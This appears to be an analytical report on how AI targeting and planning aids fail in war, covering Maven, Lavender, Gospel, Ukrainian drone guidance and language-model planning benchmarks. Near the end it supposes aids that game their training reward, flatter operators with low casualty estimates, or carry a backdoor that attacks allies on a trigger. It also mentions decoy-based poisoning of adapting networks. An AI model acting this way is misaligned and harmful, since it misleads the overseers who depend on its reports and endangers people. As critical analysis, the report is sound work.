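Project Maven began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its early software labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 it identified trees as people and rocks as buildings. Accounts of its early accuracy differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites about 80 per cent accuracy for people, vehicles and buildings after one week of combat trials in the Middle East. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, says that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its first use in Somalia.

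These figures may come from different deployments, but both could be true of the same software. If a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 90 other things as vehicles, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, and 53 per cent of its detections are wrong. An accuracy figure for a detector is of little use without a count of false alarms.

The clearest comparison with people comes from Bloomberg reporting in 2024, relayed in the Kyiv Independent's *NYT*. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, but Maven's rate fell to 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises the same reporting, says that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped in other environments. There is no matching figure for soldiers in snow, who probably also did worse, so it is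 unclear whether Maven's accuracy fell further than theirs.

According to Manson's book, models' success rates similarly fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. We would expect such a drop if the networks had partly learned the background. But the people, their clothes and the cover they walked through had probably changed too, so the figures don't show how much of the drop was due to the background.

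In Ukraine, the software also struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A wreck without a turret doesn't look like the tanks in a typical training set, and whether it should count as a tank depends on what the commander wants to know. Somebody counting destroyed vehicles would want it labeled a tank, but somebody choosing what to attack next usually wouldn't.

Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Suppose it searches 100 square kilometres that contain 50 tanks. If it finds 60 per cent of them, it makes 30 correct detections and 1,000 incorrect ones, so about 3 per cent are correct. In snow, it would find half as many tanks, and about 1.5 per cent of its detections would be correct. But analysts can narrow the search or ignore low-confidence detections, so the list they see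 may be much more accurate.

A recogniser with these weaknesses can still help people. In one test, Maven took less than a second to spot a shepherd whom an analyst had needed 40 seconds to notice before a planned drone strike. Kraus describes a live raid in which Maven detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. In both cases Maven supplemented what people could see, and they could check the result.

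SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from a Washington policy organisation, takes a much more favourable view, arguing that automated image analysis has matured and that American institutions have been too slow to use it. It bases this claim on two functions, detecting changes across wide areas and monitoring objects over time. Both may well be more mature than identifying types of vehicle in unfamiliar places. A change-detection program compares new pictures of a place with earlier ones, so it depends less on having seen a similar place in training. It is still vulnerable to shifts in conditions, such as the first snow of winter, which changes every picture at once.

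### Radar pictures

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves. It works at night and through cloud, but a vehicle's radar picture depends heavily on the viewing angle. A metal corner that reflects strongly from one direction may be almost invisible from another.

Most public research on recognising vehicles in these pictures has used MSTAR, a collection made in the 1990s by the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. In the standard test, researchers train a program on pictures taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and test it on pictures from 15 degrees. In 2016 Sizhe Chen and colleagues published a network that got 99.1 per cent right on ten types of vehicle. In a separate test with four types, they trained it at 17 degrees and tested it at about 30, and it got 96.1 per cent right. Its error rate was more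 than four times as high, even though there were fewer types to distinguish. Its accuracy still fell much less than that of the Air Force's missile recogniser seems to have fallen.

The MSTAR scores may still overstate how well programs recognize vehicles, because programs could be partly recognizing the soil and grass around each vehicle. Many of the vehicles were each photographed on their own patch of ground, and the same patch appears in both the training and the test pictures. Schumacher and Schiller reported in 2005 that a program could often name the vehicle from the ground alone, after the vehicle had been removed from the picture.

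Because real radar pictures of enemy vehicles are scarce, researchers also train networks on simulated ones, which differ from real pictures in ways that can easily mislead a network. In 2021 Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks only on simulated pictures, and the networks correctly identified the vehicles in more than 95 per cent of real ones. The team used altered copies of the training pictures, changes to the training method and ensembles of networks. This is good evidence that engineers can narrow a known gap between simulated and real pictures. However, the team could test each idea on real pictures of the same vehicles, which an air force may not have for a new enemy launcher.

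A much larger collection, ATRNet-STAR, followed in 2025, with more than 190,000 radar images of 40 vehicle types. Its designers varied the scene, viewing angle and radar band separately, so researchers can tell which change causes a failure. They could not do this with the Air Force experiment.

### Tests across places and years

Outside the military, researchers have built public tests in which the training and test pictures deliberately differ. WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, includes satellite pictures of buildings and land, with 62 labels such as hospital, school and military facility. A network trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 correctly labelled about 60 per cent of other pictures from those years and 53 per cent of pictures from 2016 to 2018. Accuracy was much lower, at 32 per cent, on the later pictures of Africa, which had supplied about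 one training picture in fifty. Training methods designed to cope with such shifts generally did no better than ordinary training.

Wild-Time, a 2022 collection of datasets by Huaxiu Yao and colleagues, focuses on change over time. In one test, a network learned to classify portraits from older American high-school yearbooks as male or female, and was then tested on later ones. Accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 80 per cent as hairstyles and clothes changed. Across five datasets, performance dropped by about 20 per cent on average, and none of the 13 methods the researchers compared solved the problem. These changes took years or decades, but an army can change how its vehicles look in a day by repainting them.

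*Accuracy on the Line*, published by John Miller and colleagues in 2021, reported a more encouraging result. They compared many models on an ordinary test and a shifted one, and found that the two scores usually rose together along a nearly straight line after a standard rescaling of the percentages. This held for ordinary photographs and for the WILDS satellite pictures. If the pattern also holds for a decision aid, a developer who improves the aid's ordinary score can expect its shifted score to improve too, although the gap between the two may remain.

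This is compatible with D'Amour's result because the two concern different comparisons. A model that scores 80 per cent on the ordinary test will probably do better after a shift than one that scores 60, but the line is little help in predicting which of two models that both score 80 will do better. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On pictures of tumour tissue, for example, models with similar ordinary scores did very differently when the pictures came from a new hospital.

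Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the straight line can result from averaging. In widely used shifted tests, they found groups of pictures on which models with better ordinary scores did worse. Some groups made up more than half of the test. They chose the groups by looking for this pattern, so the result doesn't show how often an aid will meet such pictures in use. But it means an overall improvement can hide a decline in one kind of terrain, much as the average WILDS score hid the poor results in Africa.

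### Larger pretrained models

Developers now often start from a model already trained on hundreds of millions of pictures and captions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with text. In zero-shot classification, it compares a picture with a short description of each possible label, so it needs no labelled examples of the particular task.

CLIP greatly narrowed some of the gaps. A conventional network and the largest version of CLIP both scored 76 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and rooms, the conventional network fell to 33 per cent and CLIP only to 72. One of the larger versions of Meta's Perception Encoder, a similar model from 2025, scored about 84 per cent on ImageNet and 85 on ObjectNet. ObjectNet covers fewer kinds of object, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable,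 but the large fall seen in earlier networks has gone.

CLIP may do well on shifted tests partly because its hundreds of millions of training pictures probably include many that resemble the test pictures. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this explanation in research published in 2025. They removed drawings, paintings and similar pictures from the training data, trained versions of CLIP on only the natural photographs that remained, and then tested them on the kinds of picture they had removed. Much of CLIP's advantage disappeared. Larger collections help by covering more conditions, which is very useful for pictures that are common on the internet but less so for classified radar images or pictures of a secret launcher.

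The gap has also narrowed on the WILDS satellite test but hasn't closed. By 2022, models built from CLIP got roughly 47 per cent right in the worst region, up from 32, while their average was close to 70.

The Perception Encoder that did so well on household objects had very uneven results on military vehicles. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used it without further training to identify vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine. The labels were broad, such as military truck, armoured personnel carrier and self-propelled artillery. The model got 81 per cent right in the first video, 45 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third.

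The first video was full of snow, so snow alone does not cause every recogniser to fail, though it seems to have caused Maven's to. The second video's low score is most likely due to poor picture quality, though its vehicles and viewpoint may also have been harder. The researchers used 289 pictures from the videos, but pictures from the same video share the same weather and camera, so the test is closer to three separate cases than to 289. All three videos were public, and the model may already have been trained on them, which would make its scores too high.

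The TNO team also added artificial rain, snow, motion blur and black bars to photographs of dogs. A conventional network they had trained to recognise 93 breeds fell from 90 per cent to 38 per cent. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because a bar across a dog's head hides information that a person would also need.

The main purpose of the study was to find such failures automatically. A program grouped similar test pictures, a language model described what each group had in common, and the researchers checked how accurate the classifier was on each group. The method worked fairly well on the dog pictures. Even among the undamaged photographs, it found a group of 14 with blur and cluttered backgrounds on which the classifier got only 71 per cent right. It told some kinds of damage apart but not others, sorting the damaged photographs into three groups: one for rain and snow, one mostly for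 motion blur and pictures with a section blacked out, and one for black bars.

The method was much less useful on the military pictures. It mostly grouped them by which of the three videos they came from, which the researchers could have learned from the file names. For the group from the poor-quality video, the language model listed silhouette, colour, angle, background and lighting, but not the poor quality. Alblas and colleagues suggest this is because military vehicles are rare in the model's training data and their surroundings vary too little. Another possible reason is that they used the Perception Encoder both to classify the vehicles and to group the pictures. If it represents blurred vehicles poorly, it may do both jobs badly.

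### Adapting while in use

Retraining a recogniser for new conditions takes time, because people have to collect and label new pictures first. Test-time adaptation is meant to avoid this delay by adjusting the network on unlabelled pictures as they arrive, which could shorten the update cycle from months to seconds.

One of the best-known methods is Tent, which Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021. In many networks, each layer rescales its numbers using averages from the training pictures. Tent replaces these with averages from the latest batch of pictures, which can cancel much of the effect of fog or a darker camera. It then changes a small number of weights to make the network's answers more certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ*p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives each label. For two labels, the entropy is 0.61 if the probabilities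 are 70 and 30 per cent, 0.20 if they are 95 and 5, and zero if the network is completely certain.

Tent often works when the new conditions stay the same and most of the network's answers are still right, because it then reinforces more right answers than wrong ones. But it lowers the entropy of wrong answers just as readily as that of right ones. If snow leads the network to give a launcher a 70 per cent chance of being a lorry, Tent increases that percentage. The changed weights then affect the next batch, and the errors can build on one another. In the extreme case, the network gives every picture the same label with complete certainty, which reduces its entropy to zero, the best possible score by Tent's measure.

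A changing stream of pictures makes this more likely. The network may still be adjusting to fog when the fog lifts, and it carries those adjustments into clear weather. The mix of objects also causes problems. If a drone follows a column of tanks, every picture in the batch shows a tank, so the new averages reflect tanks as well as the weather. Rescaling the network's numbers by those averages can remove some of the features that distinguish a tank from a lorry.

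In 2023, Ori Press and colleagues tested methods that adjust a neural network during use, on a very long stream of photographs in which the type and strength of the damage changed gradually. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed for long use, eventually did worse than a network that was never adjusted. A simple alternative, which adjusted the network but reset it to its original weights at regular intervals, did as well as or better than the more elaborate methods.

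Choosing how often to reset the network involves a compromise much like the one the designers of gun computers faced. Frequent resets leave the network little time to adapt, while rare ones give its errors longer to build up. The best interval depends on how fast conditions change, which the developers may not know in advance. Resets also cannot help with concept drift, because the network cannot learn from unlabelled pictures that the enemy has begun to use captured tanks.

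An enemy could also exploit the adaptation. Tong Wu and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker who controls a small share of the pictures in a batch can change the network's predictions for the rest. On a battlefield, the enemy could introduce some of those pictures by putting out decoys for the drone to film.

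## What do recent wars and simulations show about AI targeting and planning aids?

AI targeting aids are harder to evaluate in combat than on test images, which come with the right answers. No army has published how often its aids were right in combat, so outsiders rely on leaks, groups that record casualties, and companies with products to sell. Researchers can measure language-model planning aids more exactly, but they do it in simulations.

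### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had used a program called Lavender in Gaza to mark as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Their investigation, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gives each person a score from 1 to 100, though Fortune could not verify the unnamed officers' accounts.

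Human Rights Watch (2024) worked out how Lavender probably works, mainly from a talk in February 2023 by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists". It starts with people the army already suspects, finds what they have in common in surveillance data, and scores everybody else by how closely they match. Officers reportedly choose the score above which a person can become a target. Engineers call this way of scoring people positive-unlabelled learning, because only the suspects have a label. Nobody has confirmed that the rest are civilians, so it is hard to measure how often the program is wrong about them.

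According to the investigation quoted in Longreads (2024), the army knew that Lavender made errors in about 10 per cent of cases, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. That check would miss any man marked by mistake. At those rates, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would be wrongly marked, and one officer could approve the whole list in just over 200 hours.

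According to +972, the 10 per cent figure came from a manual check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war. That sample is large enough to be useful, but the checkers presumably relied on the army's own intelligence and could have repeated its mistakes. The share of wrong names would also rise whenever officers lowered the threshold. Finally, the figure describes October 2023, and life in Gaza changed enormously after that.

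The change matters because such a program may treat repeated changes of phone or address as suspicious. Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, listed these among the possible signs in a 2021 book that described a similar "target machine". Nobody outside the army knows whether Lavender uses them. If it does, the war removed most of their value, because virtually all residents had to leave their homes within about ten months, according to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*.

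Suppose 2 per cent of men are militants, and in peacetime half of the militants and 5 per cent of the other men move house often. A man who moves often then has a 17 per cent chance of being a militant. If war forces 95 per cent of both groups to move often, that chance falls to 2 per cent, the same as for any man picked at random. A program that keeps its peacetime weights would still give 17 per cent to nearly every man in the territory. This is concept drift, so new surveillance data can't correct it unless somebody also finds out who is a militant now.

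Tracking people by phone causes a related problem. Human Rights Watch points out that people in a war may change numbers or devices when networks fail, so a phone doesn't reliably show where its owner is. It confirmed that the army has a tool, reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", that alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. If that person has given the phone to a brother, the tool tracks the brother instead.

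The IDF denies most of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or try to predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible to attack. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who similarly describe using such tools as only a very preliminary part of targeting.

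The IDF's denial of using any predictive system is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 talk. However, the officer was describing a tool first used in 2021, so the talk doesn't prove how the army chose targets two years later. The conflicting accounts of how targets were checked are easier to reconcile, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the six officers describe what they say people did. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected would settle much of this dispute, but the army has not released any.

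### Gospel and the evacuation map

Gospel, another Israeli program, proposes buildings and other structures to attack. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably learns in the same way as Lavender, but much less is known about it, and there is no published error rate. The firmest public figure is for its speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new machine had produced 100 in a day, half of which were attacked. That is 730 times the earlier rate, but it does not measure how many of the targets were correct.

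A third Israeli tool shows more clearly how war can spoil the data a decision aid relies on. To monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza in October 2023, the army tracked more than a million mobile phones and coloured a map of 620 blocks by how many residents seemed to have left. Officers told journalists that the map informed what they could attack and with which weapons. By then Israel had cut Gaza's power lines and its only power station had shut down for lack of fuel, so phones could go dead without their owners having left.

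If 700 of the 1,000 phones normally active on a block run out of battery, the map shows that 70 per cent of the residents have left, even if everybody is at home. An officer who used that map to estimate civilian deaths would underestimate them by a factor of more than three. Human Rights Watch also found that population figures the army had put online, apparently by accident, matched a census about ten years old. It did not link either problem to a particular attack, and the army may have had other sources that corrected the errors.

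### Maven in Somalia

Project Maven's software reached Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017, according to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars that draws on Katrina Manson's book. Shabibi compares the two years before that month with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
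|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to roughly 31 in 153, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

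The comparison cannot separate Maven's effects from those of other changes in the campaign. In 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to use more private contractors.

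The timing also suggests that the policy mattered. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration, more than half of Airwars' total for the two years before Maven. If nearly all of them came before December, strikes had already risen from about two a month to nearly four before Maven arrived. They averaged more than six a month afterward. This comparison is rough because the two organisations count strikes differently.

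Maven may still have contributed to the later rise, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the data, but the data can't show that Maven increased harm either. To show that, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven, which the Pentagon rarely discloses and may not always know. Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, a weak secondhand source, reports that the US military could not say whether AI had helped choose the target of a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a student, although an official had said that Maven was used in that night's operation.

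The casualty counts are imperfect but better than the official ones of the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that in 2019 the US command for Africa claimed its more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. Yet a Pentagon inquiry accepted that a strike in April 2018 had killed a woman and child, according to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023). Airwars' evidence varies in strength. The Intercept (2020) reported that 31 of the 61 events since 2007 in Airwars' records had either official confirmation or at least two credible sources.

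In that 2018 strike, staff watched live video of everyone who got into a pickup truck, logged each adult male, and mistook the woman and her four-year-old daughter for one man. No published evidence links Maven to this error. The human screeners we would compare the software with were also making fatal mistakes.

Palantir's spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reported reply contains no figures. Bot Mutiny found no reply from the Pentagon in the article.

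Shabibi also describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven apparently detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but could not show who was inside.

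### Drones that steer themselves in Ukraine

Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine by radio, watching video from the drone. Jamming or a hill often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres before the target. With autonomous terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target while the link still works. A small onboard computer then searches each new video frame for the best match to what the pilot marked, and steers to keep that match in the centre of the frame.

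This avoids the main weakness of the wartime gun computers, because the drone keeps correcting its course until it hits. If the drone takes half a second to respond and a lorry brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the error is only about 0.6 metres. The computer needs only to recognise the same object from one frame to the next, not to identify lorries in general. It can still lose the object behind smoke or trees, or drift onto a similar patch of background.

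The claimed gains from AI guidance are large. In 2024 Max Makarchuk of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told Reuters that most drone units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and forecast that AI-guided drones could reach about 80 per cent. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance had raised success rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The two starting figures probably differ so much because they describe different pilots or conditions, and neither claim comes with a published count of flights.

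A drone's hit rate also depends on which flights are counted. If only half of the drones launched get close enough to lock onto a target, and 80 per cent of those hit it, the success rate per launch is 40 per cent, though a manufacturer could truthfully advertise 80 per cent.

Drones that find targets by themselves have a harder task. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged." He builds such systems and has little reason to understate their abilities, so his estimate is more credible than a sales claim. But he gave no counts, and we don't know how many of the same targets a pilot would have found. Terminal guidance partly avoids the problem because the pilot does the searching, but it doesn't help against a tank the pilot can't see.

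### Planning with missing and contradictory reports

A language-model planning aid reads a description of a situation and proposes a course of action. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to write plans for 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. Other language models marked each plan out of ten, with three points each for choosing targets and allocating forces, and two each for timing and protecting friendly troops. Li and colleagues rescaled the marks to run from 0 to 1 and also checked the plans against the laws of war, using checklists by military lawyers.

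The overall scores here are averages across all types of terrain, weighted by the number of scenarios:

| Model | Overall | Open or desert | Urban | Legal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 79.0% |
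| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 75.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 31.0% |

To imitate the confusion of war, Li and colleagues deleted 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the sentences in each scenario. In a separate test, they replaced the same percentages of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. Every model received the same deletions and replacements.

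Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model, still scored well with small gaps. Its score fell from 0.84 to 0.82 with 20 per cent of the sentences missing, to 0.74 with 40 per cent and to 0.52 with 60 per cent. Contradictions lowered it much more, to 0.48 with 40 per cent of the facts replaced. Replacing the same share of facts lowered the score of Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest model, from 0.17 to 0.06. Li and colleagues report that the other models also deteriorated badly.

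The way the models failed is more worrying than their scores. When facts were missing, they did not reliably become more cautious or ask for more information. If a scenario left out details of terrain and nearby civilians but still included troop numbers, they often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other, so an officer who read only the finished plan might not know that the reports had disagreed.

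Some of the fall that Li and colleagues call a collapse was unavoidable. If a deleted sentence gave the main target's location, no planner could choose that target except by luck. The marking scheme also gives no points for asking a question, so a cautious officer might lose marks too. Without scores from human planners on the same damaged scenarios, we can't tell how much of the fall is due to weaknesses in the models. The same is true of the lower scores in cities, where planning is also harder for people.

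The marking adds more uncertainty because three of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, also served as the judges, and language models tend to overlook errors they would make themselves. On 27 scenarios that human experts had also assessed, the three judges agreed with the experts 85 to 93 per cent of the time. That level of agreement is enough to distinguish 92 per cent compliance from 31 per cent, but it is weak support for ranking the top three models, which are only a few percentage points apart.

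Small models can run on a laptop without a network connection, and developers often compress them by storing each weight with fewer bits. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per weight to 4 cut its legal compliance from 31 per cent to 7.5 per cent and its planning score from 0.17 to 0.10. A test of the full model would therefore be a poor guide to how the compressed one performs in a vehicle. Even when compressed, the small models took 17 to 20 seconds on average to answer, which exceeded the researchers' five-second limit.

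The commercial models also sometimes refused to plan. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent. All three closed models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the levels of violence were similar. A staff that practised on one region could find that its aid refused to plan for another.

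Asking models to reason step by step before answering helped a little. Among the five models with this feature, legal compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average and the planning score by 0.02. Li and colleagues think models are less likely to break a law they have just written down.

Newer models have replaced most of those in the test. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have released successors to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, and Meta has replaced Llama 4 with its Muse models. Phi-3 Mini and Llama-3.2-3B date from 2024 and were already old when Li and colleagues tested them, so these two models' scores probably understate what small models can do. The exact scores date from early 2026. It is not known whether newer models handle contradictory reports better, but rerunning the test could show this.

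### Unlawful strikes and reworded questions

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, all now out of date) play governments in 90 simulated crises across three regions. Over several turns, the models chose from a fixed list of actions that included attacks on civilian objects. All three chose some of these attacks. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90.

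Drinkall also gave the strikes a value for expected civilian casualties. The average rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a short test would have made the models look more restrained than they were. But the rates depend partly on which actions the models could choose from. They couldn't choose an unlawful strike that wasn't on the list, and more lawful options might have changed their choices. Drinkall presents the study as a proof of concept and does not claim that it predicts how systems adapted for military use would behave.

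An aid should also give much the same advice when two officers ask the same question in different words. Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth tested this in 2024 with five language models, including GPT-4o. They described a military crisis, asked each model for advice in its own words, and used another program to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. All five gave inconsistent advice, and some of their recommendations had almost nothing in common.

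The researchers then turned off the random element in how the models choose words and changed only the phrasing of the prompt. For most of the models, rewording could cause more inconsistency than the random element had. These models were not even precise, and an officer who asks only once cannot see that. Two different plans can still both be good, and two human advisers would also disagree. The models are all several generations old, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

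### Trained staffs and the case for speed

In these simulations the model's answer is the final decision. A real staff would choose what to ask, compare the answer with other intelligence, and reject some bad plans. They might also accept a bad plan because it was fluent and arrived first, as the pilots did with the computer's poor route. A simulation without people can't show whether staff would reject bad plans more often than they accept them. The armed forces may also use versions of the models with extra training and different instructions.

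Some studies include people, but they address narrower questions. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues had teams of national security experts and language models play the same roles in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups often made similar choices overall but differed on particular actions, and the simulated team members hardly argued with one another. This suggests that models are a poor substitute for a staff, but it doesn't show how a staff would perform with a model.

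The US Air Force has come closer to testing that in a series of exercises called DASH. After one in 2025, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said that AI produced more options than people, and faster, but that not all of its options were workable. After a later exercise, the Air Force reported that 97 per cent of the best program's solutions were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those from people, who took about 19 minutes. These are the Air Force's own figures, for problems its organisers had designed. They are evidence that the tools can help with a familiar kind of problem, but they don't show what happens when the problem changes.

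The most detailed public case for benefits is a 2024 CSET study by Emelia Probasco of how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises. She reported that about 20 people could roughly match the targeting performance of a cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's commanders wanted to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack or reject. Smaller staffs are easier to hide and protect, and faster ones can attack a mobile launcher before it moves. But if 20 people share 1,000 decisions an hour, each person has 72 seconds per decision on average.

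Palantir makes even larger claims. In an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, while for the war with Iran one person did the equivalent work on twice as many targets in two weeks. He called this a 50-fold gain in productivity, but his other figures imply more than 1,000-fold, so they can't all be right. If one person did plan 2,000 targets in two weeks, working twelve hours a day, each target got about five minutes. That might be enough to confirm a fresh, well-documented target, but it leaves little time to discover that a building in an old naval compound has become a school, as had happened in Minab.

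## How do failures of learned systems differ from those of older automation?

Guns aimed by the computers of the world wars missed aircraft that turned, and Maven's software failed to detect tanks in snow. Both aids met conditions their makers had not prepared them for. But how people find and fix such a fault depends on whether a person wrote the aid's rules or a training program derived them from examples. Here, older automation means mechanical computers and hand-written programs such as Patriot's classifier.

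| | Older automation | Learned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Where the assumptions lie | In equations, gears and written rules | Mostly in the training data and its labels |
| Whether makers can state the limits in advance | Often for a simple device, less often for a large program | Only roughly, after tests in many conditions |
| How visible a failure is | Sometimes obvious, often silent | Usually silent, because the system still gives an answer |
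| How far copies share errors | All copies share a design fault, though wear varies | Identical copies share every error, and retrained ones share many |
| How quickly people can find and correct a fault | Often slow to find, then quick to fix | Often slow to find and hard to explain, though retraining can be quick |
| What a correction may break | Mainly the parts that depend on the change | Possibly any of the system's answers |

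### Assumptions and limits

An engineer could find a gun computer's weak point by reading its equations, which had no term for acceleration. The RAF's investigators could look up Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and judge them too broad.

A learned system has no written list of assumptions to check. ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* explains that the system itself can produce the assumptions that a programmer would otherwise have written. If a network has learned to associate launchers with sand, a developer who prints every weight won't find a single one that holds the link, because thousands contribute to it. Developers can still count how many training pictures show launchers on sand or in snow, which gives a rough idea of the system's limits. Users of a commercial language model usually can't make a similar check because they don't have its training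 data.

An image classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, though its answer to a slightly different picture is hard to predict. Because learned systems can be this repeatable, the ICRC's contrast is weaker than it sounds when it says that rule-based systems always give the same output for the same input, while learned ones work on probabilities.

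Engineers may not know the limits of software built from written rules either. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that rigorous testing can reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. The paper also describes how eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they first crossed the international date line. The engineers obviously knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

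Learned systems and older automation can both face far too many combinations of conditions to test. With ten factors, such as weather and viewing angle, and five settings for each, there are almost 9.8 million combinations. But if testers can see from a hand-written program's code that the factors form two groups of five that never affect each other, they can test each group separately, with 6,250 tests in all. They can rarely divide the tests for a neural network this way, because most of its inputs can affect most of its outputs.

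### Silent failures

Older automation often fails silently, as the Mark 14 torpedo and the Patriot's drifting clock did. Silent failure is harder to avoid in learned systems because, as Jatho and Kroll point out, they still give an answer when nothing they have learned applies.

Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune made pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. A neural network identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The network is now very old, and the researchers had searched for pictures that would fool it, so the result doesn't show how often such mistakes happen by accident.

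Some failures of newer models could be mistaken for good performance. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give the example of an aid that learns to favour targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones, because its training rewarded the wrong thing. Another aid might give too low an estimate of civilian casualties because its operators want a low one. Someone might also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but attacks allied forces when a particular trigger appears.

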